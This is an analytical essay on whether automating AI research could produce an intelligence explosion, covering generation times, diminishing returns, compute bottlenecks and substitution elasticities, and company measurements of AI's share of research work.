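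In practice, feedback comes in rounds, because a laboratory must design and train a system before it can use it to design the next one. Suppose that a system's quality starts at 1 and in each round increases by the square of its current value. If a round takes six months, quality rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 over two and a half years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but quality is always finite. In the continuous version of the same rule, d*A*/d*t* = *A*² with *t* measured in half-years, quality *A* reaches infinity after six months.

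Ord proves that in a process made up of rounds, quality becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total;
- quality eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue.

Quality can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough. If the *n*th round takes 6/*n* months, so that the rounds last six months, three months, two months and so on, their total grows without limit and quality never becomes infinite. If the first round takes six months and each later round is 10 per cent shorter than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into 60 months, and quality could become infinite even if every round added the same small amount. But any minimum length for a round, even a day, rules out infinite growth here, as it does in the speed explosion, however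 much each round achieves.

A nuclear reactor shows how much generation time can matter. Yudkowsky describes the first one, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each round of fission produced about 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

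In AI, training may be the slow step. At ten times today's pace, software quality in GovAI's example would double about every two weeks. If each new system still needed a three-month training run, it would have to be about a hundred times as good as the one before to keep up that average pace. Developers could avoid this by improving an existing model in many short rounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also argues that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so AI could keep shortening them. Ord agrees that generation times could fall a long way but expects them to reach a minimum for each kind of feedback. For example, an AI system might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he thinks it would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

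He considers it quite plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases:

- At first people do the research, and progress is roughly exponential.
- As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate itself rises.
- When the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
- Finally the system approaches some limit, and progress levels off.

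The limit might come from physics, but it could be much lower. Ord's examples include the best silicon chips can do, the best neural networks can do, and a lack of data on subjects nobody has written about. Two explosions could therefore end at very different levels. An explosion is defined here as a large acceleration, so one that levels off still counts. A laboratory in the third phase could be making ten years of progress every year.

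Ord's analysis also limits what the estimates of *r* can establish. Whether growth would run away to infinity depends on the returns at every later level of quality, and a measurement covers only a small range of those levels. Returns above 1 today could fall below 1 later, as GovAI accepts they eventually must, and returns below 1 could also rise above it. An *r* above 1 is therefore some evidence that progress would accelerate for a while after automation, but we can't tell from it how long the acceleration would last.

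### Thorstad on ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time. He considers this an extraordinary claim and argues that its supporters have not provided the strong evidence it needs. He also gives reasons to expect that growth won't keep accelerating: good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up all the others, computers face physical limits, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

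There is good evidence for his point that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by the 2010s it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of computer chips on schedule as it had in the early 1970s. But the growth model already includes this effect, as β, and the same example shows that it can be too weak to prevent acceleration. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, which gives an *r* of nearly 5. That figure is probably too high for this purpose because, as GovAI notes, Bloom and colleagues measured spending on equipment as well as labour. Still, returns stayed well above 1 even as ideas became much harder to find. Chip design did not explode, because denser chips produced few, if any, additional chip designers.

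Thorstad's argument about performance is harder to assess, since progress that looks linear on one scale can be exponential on another, as with Elo ratings in chess. His request for evidence that growth would *keep* accelerating is easier to defend. The larger the predicted explosion, the more evidence it needs. In GovAI's example, a tenfold speed-up takes 8.5 doublings of software quality. By Epoch AI's disputed estimate, the field achieved more than 14 doublings between 2012 and 2023, although rapidly growing compute helped. It is therefore not far-fetched to expect returns to hold up for another 8.5 doublings. Expecting them to hold up until a machine is as far above the most capable person as that person is above a mouse requires much more confidence, and no measurement so far supports it.

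### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* argues that no mind is intelligent on its own. A human brain works well because it has a human body, an upbringing and a civilisation full of books, tools and other people. Most people with exceptionally high IQs do not make exceptional discoveries, which suggests to him that circumstances often limit achievement more than brainpower does. No single person has designed anything more intelligent than a person, and he expects that if such a thing is ever built, civilisation as a whole will build it. A better brain in a machine would therefore not be enough to start an explosion.

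One can accept most of this without accepting the conclusion. An AI system inside an AI company would have access to the company's code, records and computers, along with nearly everything people have published. The company could also run many copies of the system that work together. If civilisation designs better minds, a large group of automated researchers could become a growing part of that civilisation.

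Chollet also argues that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. His main example is science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown enormously. Yet he judges that science advances at a roughly steady pace, because each advance takes more effort than the last and bottlenecks appear elsewhere. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts him among the critics who think such constraints or diminishing returns would prevent AI from rapidly getting beyond human control.

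Yudkowsky has the strongest answer to this. People have used their discoveries to improve farming, machines and science, but they could never use them to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. The growth model also reflects this limit. While people do the research, the supply of researchers depends on births, education and budgets, and a discovery does little to increase it. Progress can then be steady even if *r* is far above 1, as it was for computer chips. The history of science is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if each discovery also increased the number or ability of the researchers.

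It is better evidence about bottlenecks. A physicist who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for the particle accelerator, and Tadepalli's model gives a similar result when AI cannot do a few essential tasks. AI research doesn't need particle accelerators or clinical trials, but its experiments still take chips and time.

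## Whether automated research would wait for hardware, and what laboratories have measured

Testing a new way to train a neural network usually means training a network with it, which takes computer chips. Automating research would give an AI company far more researchers but no more chips. A laboratory with millions of automated researchers would hardly run short of ideas, but it might have to wait for computers to test them on.

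Experiments already use most of the compute that goes into developing AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. Estimates for several Chinese companies are similar. The share for experiments may be so high because nothing can replace them, or because chips are a cheaper way than salaries to make the same progress. If chips are merely cheaper, a laboratory that suddenly had plenty of cheap researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

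### How far thinking can replace experiments

Suppose every idea needs its own experiment, and a laboratory has enough chips for ten experiments a week. It can test ten ideas a week whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. Economists would call researchers and compute perfect complements here. Now suppose instead that one researcher can always learn as much by reasoning as by using 100 chips. A thousand extra researchers would contribute as much as 100,000 extra chips, and the laboratory could do without chips altogether. Researchers and compute would then be perfect substitutes.

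Real research is somewhere in between. A good researcher can reject a hopeless idea without testing it, or design one experiment that answers several questions, but somebody still has to run the code. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. If σ is 2 and salaries double relative to the price of compute, the laboratory will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, it will keep the same ratio whatever the prices.

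The usual formula for total research effort is

effort = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour and γ is the weight of compute. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, extra researchers multiply the effort as follows.

| σ | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
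| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | about 5,000 |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can increase research effort only up to a limit. With a σ of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers would only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this formula with the growth model for research. They suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips stays the same. In the notation used earlier, growth without limit then requires

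- λ > β if σ is above 1, which is the familiar condition that *r* exceeds 1;
- (1 − γ)λ > β if σ is exactly 1;
- β < 0 if σ is below 1, so that ideas get easier to find.

In the middle case, *r* has to exceed 1.5 if compute has a weight of one third. Whitfill and Wu find the last case implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion.

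### Two answers from the same laboratories

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data for 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, training compute from Epoch AI, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of compute from the cost of renting chips.

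Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If the price change caused this, σ is 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rises about sixfold each time wages double relative to the price of compute. Researchers and compute would then be good substitutes.

But the companies may have needed more compute because their models were growing. An experiment large enough to be informative about a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times the size. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. This number is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable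 from zero, the value for perfect complements.

They repeated both calculations with different parts of the data and different ways of measuring prices.

| Data | σ if compute is what counts | σ if near-frontier experiments are what count |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

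Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 estimate is on the other side of the dividing line at 1. Its margin of error includes 1. Even if the estimate is correct, it implies a high ceiling, because with equal weights an unlimited number of researchers could raise research effort about 325-fold. The three conditions apply to growth that continues forever, and an explosion could go a long way before reaching that ceiling.

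The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much, both results could be wrong. The second result is especially vulnerable because dividing research compute by training compute always gives one third, so the data contain no variation in the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu say this estimate "could be badly wrong".

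### How large an experiment has to be

The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. A laboratory with 100,000 chips might use all of them for 90 days for its largest training run. If only experiments of that size are informative, it can do about four a year, which would leave millions of automated researchers with very little to do. If a tenth of that size is enough, it can do 40, and if a thousandth is enough, about 4,000.

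More efficient training methods may not help. If a new method gets the same results with half the compute, the laboratory will probably use it to train a better model on all its chips, and an experiment near the size of that model will take as much compute as before. A better way of predicting the results of large runs from small ones would help. Developers already use scaling laws for this, but some ideas that look good in small runs fail in large ones. GovAI considers the evidence mixed. It suggests that AI researchers might also avoid the limit by finding kinds of experiment that need less compute, or improvements that need no experiments at all.

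Extrapolating from smaller experiments is one of the more promising ways around the hardware limit. A laboratory that shrinks its experiments from a tenth of full size to a thousandth can run a hundred times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that researchers' skill at extrapolating stays constant, which may not hold if AI becomes better than people at designing experiments. But for progress to keep accelerating, this skill would have to keep improving.

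Hardware could also hold up progress after a method has passed its tests. The transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale, and Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean. They suppose that

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Automated researchers could fill a library with excellent methods that nobody could use until there were more chips. However, people may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were expecting larger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might look for different methods and find them.

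Better data could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, with AI systems providing the labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they say that doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would nearly double their progress, researchers and compute are strong complements.

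### Training time and work that AI cannot do

A better training method can shorten a training run or improve the model, but the same saving in compute cannot do both in full. If a method halved the compute needed, a developer could train an equally good model in 45 days instead of 90, or use the full 90 days to train a better one. Shorter runs reduce the generation time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls a neglected factor in how an explosion would unfold. GovAI says there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would limit progress.

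The same chips also have to run the automated researchers, so a company with a fixed stock has to divide it among researchers, experiments and training. Tadepalli counts only the chips that run researchers. He finds that an explosion occurs in about half of his simulations, but they leave out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent it.

The tasks AI cannot do may limit automated research more than the supply of chips does. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research in fields from cancer treatment to software design, and finds that AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

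Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help from AI to cause growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and that AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes about twice as efficient. Further work on the improved process saves almost nothing, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other one too. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. AI will probably help most where results are quick to check, as when it makes a finished model run faster. It may help less with designing new kinds of network, which take longer to check.

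Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic about bottlenecks. They model a network of research fields in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They conclude that tasks only people can do would not prevent this, as long as automation advances fast enough.

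*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, World Commerce Review's plain-language account of the model, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at only 13 per cent of tasks. But this estimate is for a favourable case, because it assumes no bottlenecks from work that only people can do. With such bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would be less valuable than the last, and the growth they caused would trail off. GovAI notes that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow progress.

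### If AI also helps to make more chips

A software-driven explosion by definition involves a fixed stock of chips, but AI could also help to design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each kind of feedback could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. It says acceleration is more likely still when all three operate together. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, and the mathematical work behind them had not yet come out.

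If this is right, a shortage of chips would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. The delay could be long, because new hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install, whereas a company can deploy better software almost immediately. An acceleration that depended on new chips might not compress years of progress into months, at least until AI and robots could build chip factories much faster.

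Even without any help from AI, research that had to wait for hardware would still advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a laboratory whose share stayed constant would have ten times as much compute for experiments in a little under two years, which would sustain the kind of rapid progress the field has already had. The growth in compute might not last, however. At least 20 American data-centre projects collapsed in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and companies may eventually be unable to raise the money for further growth.

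### What the companies have measured

Because AI companies now use their own systems for research, some of these questions can now be studied with measurements. GovAI reports that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the number of lines each Anthropic engineer merges into the company's code per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This rise does not show that research is going eight times as fast, because AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and easier coding encourages people to write programs that were not worth writing before.

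Anthropic has a more informative index, which measures the share of its research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. The share was about 1 per cent early in 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic calculated it by sorting its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. The index is close to the share of automated tasks in the growth models. But the company has published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see which tasks are left. If those are the hardest ones, the index could rise quickly at first and then slow down.

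The index also does not measure speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also helped people with the tasks they still lead.

Another Anthropic test compares how well people and AI decide what to do next in a research project. In April 2026 the company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This is some evidence against the view that AI can carry out research but lacks the judgement to direct it. Still, choosing a good next step in an existing project is easier to test than choosing a two-year research programme.

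In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company would be unlikely to make that change unless its researchers found the systems useful. But the figure does not include the starting share, so it does not show how much compute remained for experiments. The share could have grown from 0.01 to 1 per cent, leaving nearly all research compute for experiments and other work, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, leaving only half.

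Tests also suggest serious weaknesses. According to GovAI, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues report that in company tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. An optimisation problem comes with a score that the system can try to raise, whereas debugging requires first working out what has gone wrong.

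Estimates of the effect on productivity vary widely. Joel Becker and colleagues at METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers less productive. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put their gain at about fourfold. The later figures probably reflect better systems, but they are people's estimates of their own output, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

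### Whether the feedback can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues used these reports to ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in chips or staff. They follow one trip around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration can sustain itself if

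(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

The return to research works like *r*, except that research effort here includes compute as well as labour. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. Judging by past models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Since the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points have to be enough to double research effort, so each point has to add about 15 per cent to it.

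For the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They treat the early model as no help to researchers and accept the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff report. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent required. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive. With the METR survey's figures, the gain is only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

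Even the 9 per cent may be too high, because it rests on the assumption that research effort rises as much as people's productivity. If labour has a weight of one third and compute the rest, with σ equal to 1, making the staff four times as productive raises research effort by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent a point. How to read the productivity surveys therefore depends partly on whether research has to wait for hardware.

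Cunningham and colleagues, however, expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can therefore understate the recent rate. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

The speed of algorithmic progress is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues used the older estimate of threefold a year, but Ho's later best guess was tenfold. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to a little over 7 per cent, so the fourfold gain would be enough. Their conclusion that the feedback cannot yet sustain itself is reasonable given the figures they chose, but the tenfold estimate is equally reasonable and would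 reverse it.

An acceleration could also begin in a narrow set of abilities. Improving algorithms takes skill at programming and optimisation, which AI can practise with quick and reliable feedback. If these skills are enough to sustain the loop, AI could get rapidly better at mathematics and software while its progress in messier work stayed slow. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. They add that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which could spread the acceleration to other fields.

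Tadepalli's paper, dated 27 October 2026, is more recent, and its result also depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The companies could narrow this range considerably by publishing how much compute they used to train their recent models. It would also help to know how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and automated researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for spending on automated researchers.
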